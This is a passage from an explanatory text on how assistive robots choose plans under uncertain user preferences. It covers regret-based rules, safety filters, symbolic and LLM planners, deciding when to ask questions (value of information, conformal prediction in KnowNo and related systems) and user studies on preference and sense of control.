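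Another cautious rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan scores below the best one available under the same hypothesis. If we leave out the migraine and add a plan D that scores 5.5 whatever Ana wants, maximin selects plan D, because 5.5 is better than plan C's worst score of 5. But if Ana wants speed, plan D scores 4.5 points below plan A, while plan C is never more than 3 points below the best plan. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects plan C.

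Caution makes more sense when the robot has little reason to trust its probabilities, for example because its β may be wrong or its evidence comes mostly from facial expressions. It also makes sense when a plan would fail completely if a guess about the world were wrong. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a simulated household robot that had to clean out drawers. A vision-language model produced a plan to grab a hidden bowl as if it were within reach, and the plan failed when the bowl was in a closed cabinet. The paper's system, RoVLaP, considered two possibilities and chose a plan that would work in either case. A wrong guess about preferences usually matters less than a wrong guess about facts like this one, since Ana still gets her breakfast if the robot takes her second-favourite route.

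### Removing unacceptable plans first

If the robot removes dangerous plans before it ranks the rest, the ranking rule doesn't need to be as cautious. In *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, Canal, Alenyà and Torras (2017) argue that a robot that touches people must be safe from the start and that users shouldn't be able to change how safe it is, so they don't count safety as a user preference.

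*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a safety filter between the arm and the model that controls it. The model proposes a short series of movements, and the filter predicts how close the gripper and anything it is carrying will come to each obstacle. The filter allows only the movements before the first one that would bring them too close. If the first movement in the series would already do so, the arm backs away and the filter checks again with new camera images.

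Wang and colleagues compared this filter with safety training. The original control model, π0.5, violated the safety constraints in 71.1% of test episodes. A version trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still violated them in 52.6%, and adding the filter to that version reduced the figure to 6.1%. The filter therefore reduced violations much more than the training did, but violations in about one in 16 episodes are still too many for a robot that carries hot tea.

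CarryOn's filter only prevents unwanted contact. In one demonstration, a vegetarian asks the robot for food. The language model that plans the meal has been told to follow a written profile, which includes the person's diet. Many vegetarians would call their diet a hard constraint, but here it depends on the language model reading and applying the profile entry correctly.

A filter also needs a rule for uncertain cases. If the robot is 95% sure that Ana can reach a spot on the table, a plan that leaves her cup there has a 5% risk of breaking a hard constraint. Demanding certainty could rule out every plan, so the designer must decide how much risk to accept for each constraint. A 5% risk of leaving a cup out of reach may be fine if someone is at home to move it, but not a 5% risk of spilling boiling water.

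### A symbolic planner for feeding and dressing

In *Generating predicate suggestions based on the space of plans*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2022) used a PDDL-type planner, also called a symbolic planner, for feeding, fitting shoes and putting on a jacket. To feed someone, the robot can approach from the front, from below or from the side, and it can take the spoon out in a straight line or with a scooping motion. The person can have preferences about how much they move their head, how close the robot comes, its speed, its force, the pace of the meal and how much the robot talks.

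Canal and colleagues express such preferences as rewards and penalties on actions, rather than as conditions on the plan, as PDDL3 would. This lets them use almost any general-purpose planner. One of their rules subtracts 15 points if the robot gets food at a speed or with a force that differs from the person's preference. Another adds 20 points if the robot brings both sleeves of the jacket at once to someone who can move both arms well. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total, so it may break a preference when that helps it reach the goal.

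The effects of such rules are easy to see, including those their designers may not have intended. The 15-point penalty applies only once, whether the speed, the force or both are wrong, so a robot that is already moving too fast loses no more points by also pressing too hard. The penalty also doesn't apply while a preference is unknown, so the planner treats an unknown preference as if Ana had none. If the planner used expected reward instead, and gave a 70% probability to Ana wanting slow movements and 30% to her wanting quick ones, it would subtract 10.5 points for moving quickly and 4.5 for moving slowly.

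Treating physical limits as preferences is more worrying, because they should be hard constraints. The 2017 taxonomy does this, so it counts someone who can't move their right arm as preferring not to use it. In the 2022 planner, preferences can change the reward but can't make an action unavailable. If the penalties are too small, the planner could choose an action that requires the person to move an arm they can't move.

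Canal and colleagues also wrote a program that suggests values for preferences nobody has set. It compares many plans with different settings and finds the setting that would raise the reward most. Its suggestions earned higher rewards than random settings in all three simulated tasks. But an expert wrote the rules that determine the reward, so the program finds the preferences that suit the planner best. Canal and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward function is poor, the suggestions may not match what users expect. Ana might accept "quick" because the robot suggested it, even though she'd be happier with "slow".

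*Adapting robot task planning to user preferences* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras, 2019) describes an earlier planner that changes its penalties with experience. The robot fits a shoe on a person's foot and can do each action in six versions, at any of three speeds and with or without announcing it first. Before the first fitting, it asks how confident the person feels with the robot (0 to 10) and how comfortable they are (0 to 5), and guesses their preferences from the answers. After each fitting, it asks how satisfied they are and adjusts the penalties. It also tracks how often each version works, because people may pull their foot away when the robot moves in a way they dislike.

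The planner weighs preferences against the chance of success. Suppose the person wants the robot to be quick, but quick approaches work only 50% of the time, while slow ones work 80% of the time. Each attempt adds 1 penalty point, and a slow one adds another 0.5 for breaking the preference. If the robot keeps trying until it succeeds, it collects an average of 1 / 0.5 = 2 points with quick attempts and 1.5 / 0.8 ≈ 1.9 with slow ones. The robot will go slowly because that total is lower. If breaking the preference added 1 point instead of 0.5, slow attempts would average 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points, and the robot would be quick, as the person wants.

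The simulated person rejected every action that didn't exactly match their preferences. The robot started by assuming the opposite preferences and corrected itself within a few fittings. A version that learned only from satisfaction ratings got stuck because it kept predicting that the rejected actions would work. Real people would probably tolerate more and give noisier ratings. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) later used similar planning methods in a study with people and real robot arms.

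### PARAssist and the tasks a person hands over

These planners choose how to do a task that the person has named. If Ana says "help me with breakfast", the robot first has to choose a task. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, describe a system that does this by learning which kinds of work a person does alone and which they give to the robot. At home it works like this:

1. A small vision-language model watches through the robot's camera and notes what the person is doing every few seconds.
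2. A larger model, GPT-5.4, looks at some of the images and rates 15 demands of each task as low, medium or high. They include strength, reaching overhead, bending down, grip, eyesight, memory and attention.
3. When the person makes a vague request, the larger model proposes ten tasks. It bases them on the scene, the person's recent actions and requests, and their activities over the past week. It gives each task a relevance score and rates its demands as if the person had to do it.
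4. A classifier estimates how likely the person is to want help with a task that has those demands. It learns from the tasks that the person did alone or asked the robot to do in the past seven days.
5. The robot multiplies the relevance score by this preference score and suggests the tasks with the highest results. The person chooses.

The classifier uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

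preference score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ v × d)))

Here d is the rating of a demand (0, 1 or 2), v is the weight the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. The sum runs over all 15 demands. The noisy-rational model gives the same formula for a choice between two options, in this case letting the robot do a task and doing it alone.

Suppose Ana has mostly asked for help when she would otherwise have had to reach overhead. The classifier has learned a weight of 2 for reaching overhead and 0 for everything else, and b is −2. The relevance scores are made up for this example.

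| Candidate task | Relevance | Preference | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour the milk | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Fetch the bowl from the high shelf | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Change the light bulb | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The robot would offer to fetch the bowl. It would have ranked the milk first if it had considered only relevance, and it could not have chosen between the bowl and the light bulb if it had considered only preference.

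Aliasghari and Nejat tested PARAssist on videos of a person doing household tasks. The person asked for help with tasks that involved reaching high in one scenario, bending down in another and heavy lifting in a third. Each scenario ended with the person starting a washing machine and saying "help me with the laundry". A good suggestion had to help start the wash and involve the kind of effort the person usually wanted help with, such as picking up a sock from the floor for the person who avoided bending.

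With more reasoning, the larger model had at least one good suggestion in its top two in 9 of 10 trials for reaching, 10 of 10 for bending and 10 of 10 for lifting. With less reasoning, it did so in 8, 10 and 7 trials. But the extra reasoning increased the average time to generate the candidates from 20 to 24 seconds to between 56 and 76 seconds. Someone who has asked for help may not want to wait a minute for a suggestion, particularly if they could have named the task themselves in a few seconds.

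The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions involved the right kind of effort in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. Without the relevance score, the first suggestion in 4 of the 10 reaching trials would not have helped start the wash. The same happened when the model received no history of what the person had been doing. Both scores therefore seem necessary, at least in these scenarios.

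The researchers also ran PARAssist on a real robot that helped a university receptionist, with members of the research group playing all the roles. The receptionist asked for an announcement without saying where. When the receptionist's earlier requests had all involved long walks, the robot went to a distant classroom. When those requests had involved remembering the class schedule, it announced a schedule change in another room.

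These results show that the system can pick up a clear pattern, but each scenario contained only one, consistent pattern, and the researchers judged the suggestions themselves. They have not yet tested whether users find the suggestions helpful.

PARAssist also gives the same preference score to tasks that have the same demands. If the tea cup and the medicine cup weigh the same and stand on the same high shelf, only the relevance score can separate them. The classifier doesn't account for why someone does a task alone, either. If Ana pours her own milk because she enjoys it, but usually asks for help with tasks that need a firm grip, the robot may keep offering to pour. It would also treat someone who can't bend down the same as someone who merely dislikes bending down.

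The overall score also leaves out how bad a mistake would be. Even if both scores were accurate, independent probabilities, their product would only be the chance that the task fits the situation and the person wants help with it. A wrong offer to fetch a bowl would count the same as a wrong offer to throw away leftovers. This is less risky when the person makes the final choice, but a robot that acted without that choice would need to compare expected rewards, which also account for how good or bad each outcome would be.

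### Language models tuned to one household

A designer can train the language model that writes the plans instead of learning a separate preference score. *LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot that puts misplaced objects where people want them. The robot explores the rooms and keeps a list of what it has seen, and the language model plans its next few actions, such as picking up a mug and placing it in a cabinet.

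Han and colleagues trained the model in two stages. It first copied example plans that explored the house or moved one object to a correct place. It then made its own plans, which scored 1 for putting an object in a correct place, -1 for moving an object that was already in a correct place, and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept only the plans with positive scores, trained the model on them and repeated the process, so the model could not learn directly from its mistakes.

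The success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of earlier language-model planners. The correct places came from a dataset of human annotators' opinions, not from a household that lived with the robot. The study therefore shows that a planner can be trained to follow a set of preferences, but not that one family could supply enough examples. *AlignBot* used training data closer to home life, about 1,500 entries based on reminders that volunteers gave a robot. Its planner succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% for GPT-4o without the reminders. Language models have improved a great deal since both studies, so an untrained model would probably do better now, but it would still lack information about a particular home, such as where Ana keeps her mugs.

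A tuned language model is much harder to check than a symbolic planner. If a robot using Canal's planner feeds someone too quickly, an engineer can find the penalty responsible, change one number and run the planner again. The engineer can also make a physical limit a condition of an action, so that no plan can violate it. In LLM-Personalize, the preference is spread across the model's internal numbers. People can read the plan before the robot carries it out, but they can't look up why the mug went into the cabinet, and the main way to correct the model is to train it on more examples, which might also change where it puts the plates. But the language model can plan for objects and wishes that nobody wrote a rule for, while the symbolic planner can use only the preferences on its list.

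As a compromise, a language model can write rules that people can read. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed videos of a robot preparing a meal to ten adults with paralysis and asked for their reactions. A language model turned comments such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into decision trees, series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a setting. For example, a tree might set the speed to slow if the robot is approaching the person. A second language model checked ten versions for faulty logic and picked the best.

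Two experts traced all 42 preferences the system had inferred and found each one correctly represented in the trees. Three occupational therapists also reviewed the results for safety. People took about six minutes to give feedback this way. When the same people compared pairs of robot settings instead, they finished only about 41 of the 153 comparisons in half an hour.

The 42 out of 42 result means only that the trees matched what the language model had inferred. The model could still have inferred the wrong things, although participants mostly agreed with the settings. The trees cover only speed, distance and how often the robot gives updates, and no robot has yet used them with the participants. But if Ana disagreed with a tree, she could at least point to the question that was wrong.

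### Finishing a task and respecting a preference

A robot can choose the right plan and still carry it out in the wrong way. Many robots now leave the movements to a vision-language-action model such as π0.5. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested whether such models follow preferences as well as instructions. Their benchmark has 312 simulated tasks, each of which combines an instruction with a preference or with none. The preferences are of three kinds:

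- Motion preferences concern the path or speed, such as keeping away from the stove.
- Skill preferences concern how the robot does one step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- User profiles describe the person and affect which object or place the robot should choose. Someone who likes to protect the table would want their mug on a coaster.

Li and colleagues scored task success and preference satisfaction separately. Satisfaction can be 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for each attempt, and is always 0 if the task fails. The table shows the results for π0.5 before and after it trained on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

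| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Before training, π0.5 almost always finished the tasks with motion and skill preferences but mostly ignored the preferences. Satisfaction was a quarter of the success rate for both kinds of preference, as it would be if every successful attempt had scored ¼. π0.5 would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark that measured only success. Without training, none of the six models that Li and colleagues tested scored above 28% for satisfaction on any kind of preference.

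Training helped a lot, but π0.5 now failed about a fifth of the tasks with skill preferences, all of which it had completed before training. The trained model also generalized poorly. When the objects were arranged in a new layout, average success fell from 85.0% to 37.5% and satisfaction from 82.5% to 28.4%. Satisfaction was 42.6% when the model had to infer the preference from a remark. For example, a remark that guests would use the food immediately meant that the robot should hurry. Adding ordinary tasks without preferences to the training raised satisfaction in these cases to 70.1%, but reduced success with motion preferences from 90.0% to 66.9%.

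Combining preferences was harder still. After learning two compatible preferences separately, the model satisfied both in only 25.0% of attempts. When two preferences contradicted each other, success fell from 73.0% to 66.0% and satisfaction from 63.4% to 47.8%, even with generous scoring that counted whichever preference the robot had followed better. The robot did not consistently favor either preference.

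Li and colleagues also tested preferences that were incompatible with the task. The robot did the task but broke the preference in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference but failed the task in 29.2%, and failed at both in 37.5%, the most common result. The benchmark did not test whether a robot could recognise the conflict or ask the person what to do.

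## Deciding when to ask the person

When an assistive robot can't tell which plan a person wants, it can often ask. But every question takes time and effort, and someone who tires easily or has trouble speaking can't answer many. The robot therefore needs to estimate whether an answer would improve its choice enough to justify the time and effort.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected reward if the robot gets an answer before it chooses, minus the expected reward if it chooses now. In the example with three breakfast plans, the robot put the chance that Ana cares mostly about speed at 60% and the chance that she cares mostly about distance at 40%. Without asking, its best choice was plan C, with an expected reward of 6.2. Now suppose it asks her and she always answers correctly. If she says speed, it uses plan A and scores 10. If she says distance, it uses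 plan B and scores 8. Before it hears the answer, its expected reward is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

The question is worth 9.2 − 6.2 = 3 points, so the robot should ask if Ana's time, effort and annoyance subtract less than 3 points.

Uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to ask. Suppose the robot has no idea which side of the plate Ana wants her cup on, but her preferred side is worth only half a point more to her than the other. Her answer would give the robot one bit of information, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from the question about speed and distance. But it would be worth only a quarter of a point on average, because a guess would be right half the time and a wrong guess would lose only half a point.

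The value also falls if Ana might answer wrongly, for example by mishearing the question or pressing the wrong button. The table shows the value of the speed-or-distance question if the robot knows how reliable she is and takes that into account.

| Chance that her answer is right | Expected reward after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 0.8 |
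| 70% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 0 |

At 70%, the answer "speed" raises the probability that she wants speed to only 78%. That is too low to justify plan A, so the robot would stay with plan C. Only the answer "distance" would change its choice. At 60%, neither answer would change its choice, so it shouldn't ask.

The wording of a robot's question can affect how reliable the answer is. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. When several objects fit a request, their robot chooses which visual attribute to ask about based on how well the attribute separates the objects and how easily people can answer. Ana could probably answer faster if asked whether she wants the red cup than if asked whether she wants the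 cup on the robot's left.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

These calculations depend on the robot's probabilities being accurate, and language models often judge their own uncertainty poorly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces according to a helper's instructions. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8% and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. The models' uncertainty also predicted their mistakes poorly. In pairs of one wrong and one right choice, the models were more uncertain about the wrong one only 55% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

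One workaround is to check whether the model contradicts itself. Aliasghari and Nejat mention an earlier system that treated a request as ambiguous if the language model proposed different actions when the objects in the scene description came in a different order. A more rigorous approach is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built it into a system called KnowNo, which works like this:

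1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the correct option in a set of past cases. The program finds a threshold low enough to keep the correct option in slightly more than the desired share of those cases.
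4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the designer has 19 past cases and wants the robot to keep the correct option in at least 90% of new ones. The designer multiplies one more than the number of cases by 0.9, which gives 18, and so sets a threshold that keeps the correct option in 18 of the 19 cases. Suppose this threshold is 0.15. Ana asks for "the cup", and the model gives the tea cup 0.62, the medicine cup 0.25 and everything else less than 0.10. Only the two cups are above the threshold, so the robot asks Ana which one she means.

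The rule works because a new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the program ranks them together. In 18 of those places, the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to more questions. In a kitchen test, KnowNo produced correct plans 87% of the time with either of two language models, but asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

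### What KnowNo guarantees

If new cases come from the same distribution as the past ones, KnowNo keeps the correct option in at least the chosen share of them. If the person also picks the correct option whenever the robot asks, and the robot can carry it out, the robot completes at least that share of tasks. For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets of past cases they might have collected.

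*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is still an average over new cases. If a tenth of Ana's requests concern her medicine, a robot could drop the correct option from all of those requests and still meet a 90% target, provided it kept the correct option for all the others.

The guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions is false. Ana's requests may differ from the past cases, for example because a designer collected those cases in a laboratory or because her preferences have changed. The description of the scene may leave out the cup she wants. Ana may also choose the wrong option. If the robot asks in two thirds of cases and a tenth of her answers are wrong, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. The arm may also drop the cup. In the kitchen test, KnowNo's plans were correct 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the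 robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Even a modest target can require many questions. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food, and the language model had information about only some of the person's preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

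KnowNo also does not account for how much a mistake would matter. If both sides of the plate stay above the threshold, the robot asks Ana about a choice worth a quarter of a point. If only one option remains, the robot acts without asking, even when that option is to give her a particular medicine. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would need separate past cases for them.

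### Newer versions of KnowNo

Training the language model to account for the threshold can reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalised a small model during training whenever another option passed the threshold along with the correct one. On simple gridworld missions, such as picking up a yellow ball, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps with a 95% target, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The table shows how the target affected the number of questions.

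| Target | Steps at which the robot asked | Missions without any question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Per percentage point, raising the target from 95% to 96% added more questions than raising it from 85% to 90%. CoFineLLM also met the 95% target in 80 missions with new objects and a new layout, where the guarantee didn't apply. This is encouraging, but the new grid was smaller and the missions were of the same four kinds. The missions were also unambiguous, so the robot asked about its own next move, such as whether to turn left, not about what the person wanted.

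KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption in its system, UPS. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts how each would end and describes the results in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the request, with "none of the above" as one of its options. If one movement remains after conformal prediction, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm.

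In one test, the user asked the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model that picks the best match will probably choose one of them. UPS first makes the model list what the person might mean, including the possibility that they are left-handed, so the model gives "none of the above" a realistic probability.

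In a task that involved putting a cup in a bin, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps with UPS, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. They intervened during 16% of steps when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as one step of intervention because answering is easier than steering an arm. That might not be true for someone with severe dysarthria, and guiding the arm may be impossible for someone with paralysis. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted movements.

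### Planning questions across many tasks

An answer can be useful more than once. If Ana's preference for speed or distance stays the same all week, a question worth 3 points today may be worth 21 points over seven breakfasts. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, which takes this into account by planning for a whole series of tasks. For each task, the robot can act alone, ask the person to teach it a skill, ask about a preference, or ask the person to do the task.

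COIL treats this as a facility location problem, like deciding where to build warehouses. Opening a warehouse costs money but makes deliveries to nearby customers cheaper. Similarly, teaching the robot a skill takes effort once but lets it do similar tasks later. Before each task, COIL compares the expected cost of all the remaining tasks with and without an answer about the person's preference. It asks the person when the expected saving is at least as large as the cost of the question.

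In one set of simulations, each task carried a penalty of 10 points if the robot did it and 80 if the person did. Asking about a preference added 20 points, and teaching the robot a skill added 50, 100 or 200. Suppose a jam jar needs opening and teaching adds 100 points. If this happens once, teaching the robot, asking where Ana wants the jar and letting the robot do the task adds up to 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 points, so it is better for her carer to do it for 80. If it happens twice, the robot's total is 140 points and the carer's is 160, so teaching is worthwhile. When the carer does the task, the robot has no reason to ask where the jar should go.

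In a simulated packing task, COIL's average cost was 11% to 17% lower than that of the best competing method, depending on the cost of teaching. With a real robot at a conveyor belt, it was 19% lower in the four runs where teaching worked. Vats and colleagues report larger savings of 12–20% and 23%, but those figures match the other method's extra cost as a percentage of COIL's cost. In a simpler gridworld, COIL saved nothing when the cost of teaching was low.

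These savings include the robot's work and penalties for its mistakes, and they depend on costs the researchers chose, so they don't directly measure human effort. At the conveyor, COIL asked an average of 1.5 preference questions instead of 14, but it also left 12.25 of the 20 tasks to the person instead of 9.75. This could be a good trade for a factory worker but not for Ana, who can't do many of the tasks. A designer would have to set a much higher cost for giving her a task and decide how to count her carer's effort. COIL also needs the list of tasks in advance and assumes preferences don't change.

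### Turning talk into preferences

A robot that decides to ask must still turn the answers into something a planner can use. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) did this for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. A language model takes two examples of how the person arranged things and writes five preferences that could explain them, such as keeping drinks together on the top shelf. It then makes a plan for each preference and generates yes-or-no questions, and the program picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about which preference is right.

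APRICOT stops asking questions when at least one plan has a low enough average regret, which is how far the plan falls short of the best one, averaged over the person's possible preferences. Plan C falls 3 points short whether Ana wants speed or distance, so a correct answer is worth 3 points. APRICOT therefore stops when even a perfect answer would be worth very little, but it doesn't weigh that value against the burden of asking a particular question.

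CLIPR, which Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, asks open questions and turns the answers into rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It looks through examples of the decisions it will have to make and asks only about things that affect them and that the person hasn't already mentioned. Later, it asks again if its accuracy drops unusually far, and it accepts a new rule only if the rule doesn't make its earlier decisions less accurate.

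Shankar and colleagues' system turns comments from people with paralysis into decision trees. The same people also filled in a questionnaire about the robot's speed, distance and updates. The table includes the results for their comments.

| Method | Participants | Burden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | None; a language model played the user in 100 cases | 2.15 questions on average | Right preference in 58% of cases |
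| CLIPR | 30 people aged 18 to 30 | Up to five questions at the start; rated less effortful and frustrating than two other methods | 84.0% of choices in familiar kinds of situation, 87.3% in new ones |
| Shankar's system | 10 adults with paralysis | 6 minutes 16 seconds on average | Not tested on new choices; participants mostly agreed with the settings |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable across studies because the tasks differed. APRICOT identified the preference correctly in 58% of cases, compared with 35% for a method that asked no questions and 39% for one that let a language model run the whole conversation. It also asked 72% fewer questions than the second method. However, it assumes that one of its five initial guesses is right.

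CLIPR's written rules helped most in familiar kinds of situations, where a method that kept the raw conversation scored 69.5%. That method scored 85.3% in new situations, so CLIPR's advantage nearly disappeared. CLIPR's accuracy was also lower, at 47.8%, when a language model played the user and the task was to put household objects away. CLIPR assumes the person will accept or reject every decision and name the right one after a rejection. This is a greater concern for daily use, because it could take far more effort than answering the five questions at the start.

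The study with people with paralysis gives the most relevant evidence about burden. People rated giving comments as less demanding than comparing pairs of settings, but the researchers required every possible comparison. A method that chose comparisons well, such as CMA-ES-IG, would need fewer. The questionnaire was a better alternative to comments than pairwise comparison was. It took only 4 minutes 10 seconds, although people found it slightly more mentally and physically demanding than giving comments. For three settings, a short questionnaire may be good enough. Comments become more useful when a robot has too many settings to list.

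### What questions do to the person

Fatigue makes questions harder to answer and can make the answers less reliable. If Ana's answers are 90% reliable in the morning and 70% reliable at night, the value of the question about speed and distance falls from 1.9 points to 0.3, and answering it also takes her more effort at night. Fatigue from one task can also carry over to the next. One of Shankar's participants was so tired after comparing pairs that giving comments felt much harder, and this person's ratings noticeably raised the group's averages for effort and frustration. A robot should therefore take its recent questions into account when it estimates how much effort the next one will require.

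The easiest kind of answer to give also depends on the person. The comments in that study ranged from 4 to 226 words, and all the participants could speak or type. Someone who selects letters by eye movement might find a yes-or-no question much easier to answer than an open one, but would then depend on the robot to ask about the right thing.

The options can also influence the answer. If the robot asks whether to pour Ana's milk quickly or slowly, either answer suggests that she wants the robot to pour, although she would rather pour it herself. KnowNo's fifth option helps only if it passes the threshold. Otherwise, Ana has to reject every option the robot offers, and she may accept the closest one to get on with breakfast, which would teach the robot a preference she doesn't have.

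Open questions can be leading too. One of CLIPR's questions asked whether the user preferred healthier options or "indulgent treats", wording that could make people give the more respectable answer. In the paper's example, the user chose healthy food but also said they liked sweets and would prefer something both sweet and healthy when possible. CLIPR turned this into a rule to "always prioritize healthy food options". Showing Ana a rule like this would let her correct it, but only if she noticed that "always" was stronger than what she had said.

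CLIPR has some protection against bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, it accepted only 8 of 33 proposed rule changes. But it checks new rules against earlier decisions whose correct answers are already known, so it can't detect that a person's first answer was wrong if nothing has tested that answer yet.

People may also give unreliable answers about situations they haven't experienced. Shankar's participants chose a distance and speed after watching videos, some filmed from the user's point of view. The researchers cite evidence that videos and live robots produce similar opinions for simple tasks, but they left out feeding and handing objects to the person. Someone comfortable with a fast robot on a screen may feel differently when it brings a spoon to their mouth. Preferences can also change with experience, and the therapists who reviewed the system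 noted that it wouldn't reduce its updates as a person became more comfortable unless asked.

So it can make sense to delay a question. On the first day, Ana may not know how she feels about a robot passing close to her chair, and an answer that is only 70% reliable is worth 0.3 points for that breakfast. After a week with the robot, her answer might be 90% reliable and worth 1.9 points each morning. Until then, the robot can use plan C.

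## What people who receive help want from the robot

A robot can ask good questions and still leave out things the person cares about. The features in the breakfast example were waiting time, close passes and open cupboard doors, which all describe the task or the robot's movements. Ana may also care who decides when breakfast starts, whether she gets to do part of the work, and who can see the pictures from the robot's camera. If the model has no features for these things, a plan can score well even if it takes away something she values more than saving a few minutes.

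| What the preference is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The result | Ana wants her cup to the left of her plate |
| The manner | She wants the robot to approach slowly |
| Who is in control | She wants to pour her own milk |
| Being watched and modelled | She doesn't want a stranger to see her kitchen |

Most methods for learning preferences cover only results and manner. For example, Shankar and colleagues offered people with paralysis settings for speed, distance and the frequency of updates, which all concern manner.

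### Whether people notice that the robot follows their preferences

In a 2021 user study, Canal and colleagues tested whether people can tell when a robot is following their preferences. Thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 39 let robot arms bring an empty spoon to their mouth, fit a shoe on their foot and help them into a jacket. Before each task, they chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak. For feeding, they also chose how close it should come. For the shoe and the jacket, they said how much they could move their foot or arm. They could pretend to have an injury.

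Everyone did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other deliberately used different ones. In the remaining task, both runs were the same and neither followed the choices. People then said which run they thought had used their preferences, or that they weren't sure.

People picked the run that had followed their choices in 47 of 60 cases, or 78%, although they had never seen the robot do the task before. When neither run had followed their choices, 18 of the 30 people said they weren't sure, but the other 12 named one of the runs. Some explained later that they had assumed one of the runs must have used their preferences. A person might therefore answer yes to a robot that asks "Did I do that the way you like?" even when it hadn't followed their preferences.

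The evidence that people valued the match is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 when one of a task's two runs had used their preferences and 3.27 when neither had. The difference was less clear for feeding than for the shoe and jacket. The statement was also leading, and nobody rated the two runs separately, so the study can't show how much people disliked the run that went against their choices.

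The distance setting for feeding also shows how manner and control can overlap. It helped determine whether the robot put the spoon in the person's mouth or held it still for them to take the food. Someone who chose "far" because the arm made them nervous might also have had to do more to feed themselves.

People can want opposite things from the same robot. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues analysed comments on CRAFTT, a feeding robot that adjusts its speed and distance according to the person's face, head movements and gaze, in *Control Without Control* (2026). None of its 26 users had a motor impairment. One user preferred CRAFTT to a non-adaptive robot because CRAFTT was faster, and another because it was slower. One liked that it came closer, which left them less to do, while another liked that it stopped further away.

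### How automation affects the sense of control

Many robot arms combine the person's steering with the robot's own. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used a common formula for this:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0, the person chooses the direction of movement, and at α = 1 the robot does. In this study, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, even at α = 1.

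Twenty-four people used the arm to grasp objects. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less strongly that it was obeying them. Longer paths went with a stronger sense of control (correlation 0.52). But in some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's sense of control was still above the middle of the scale.

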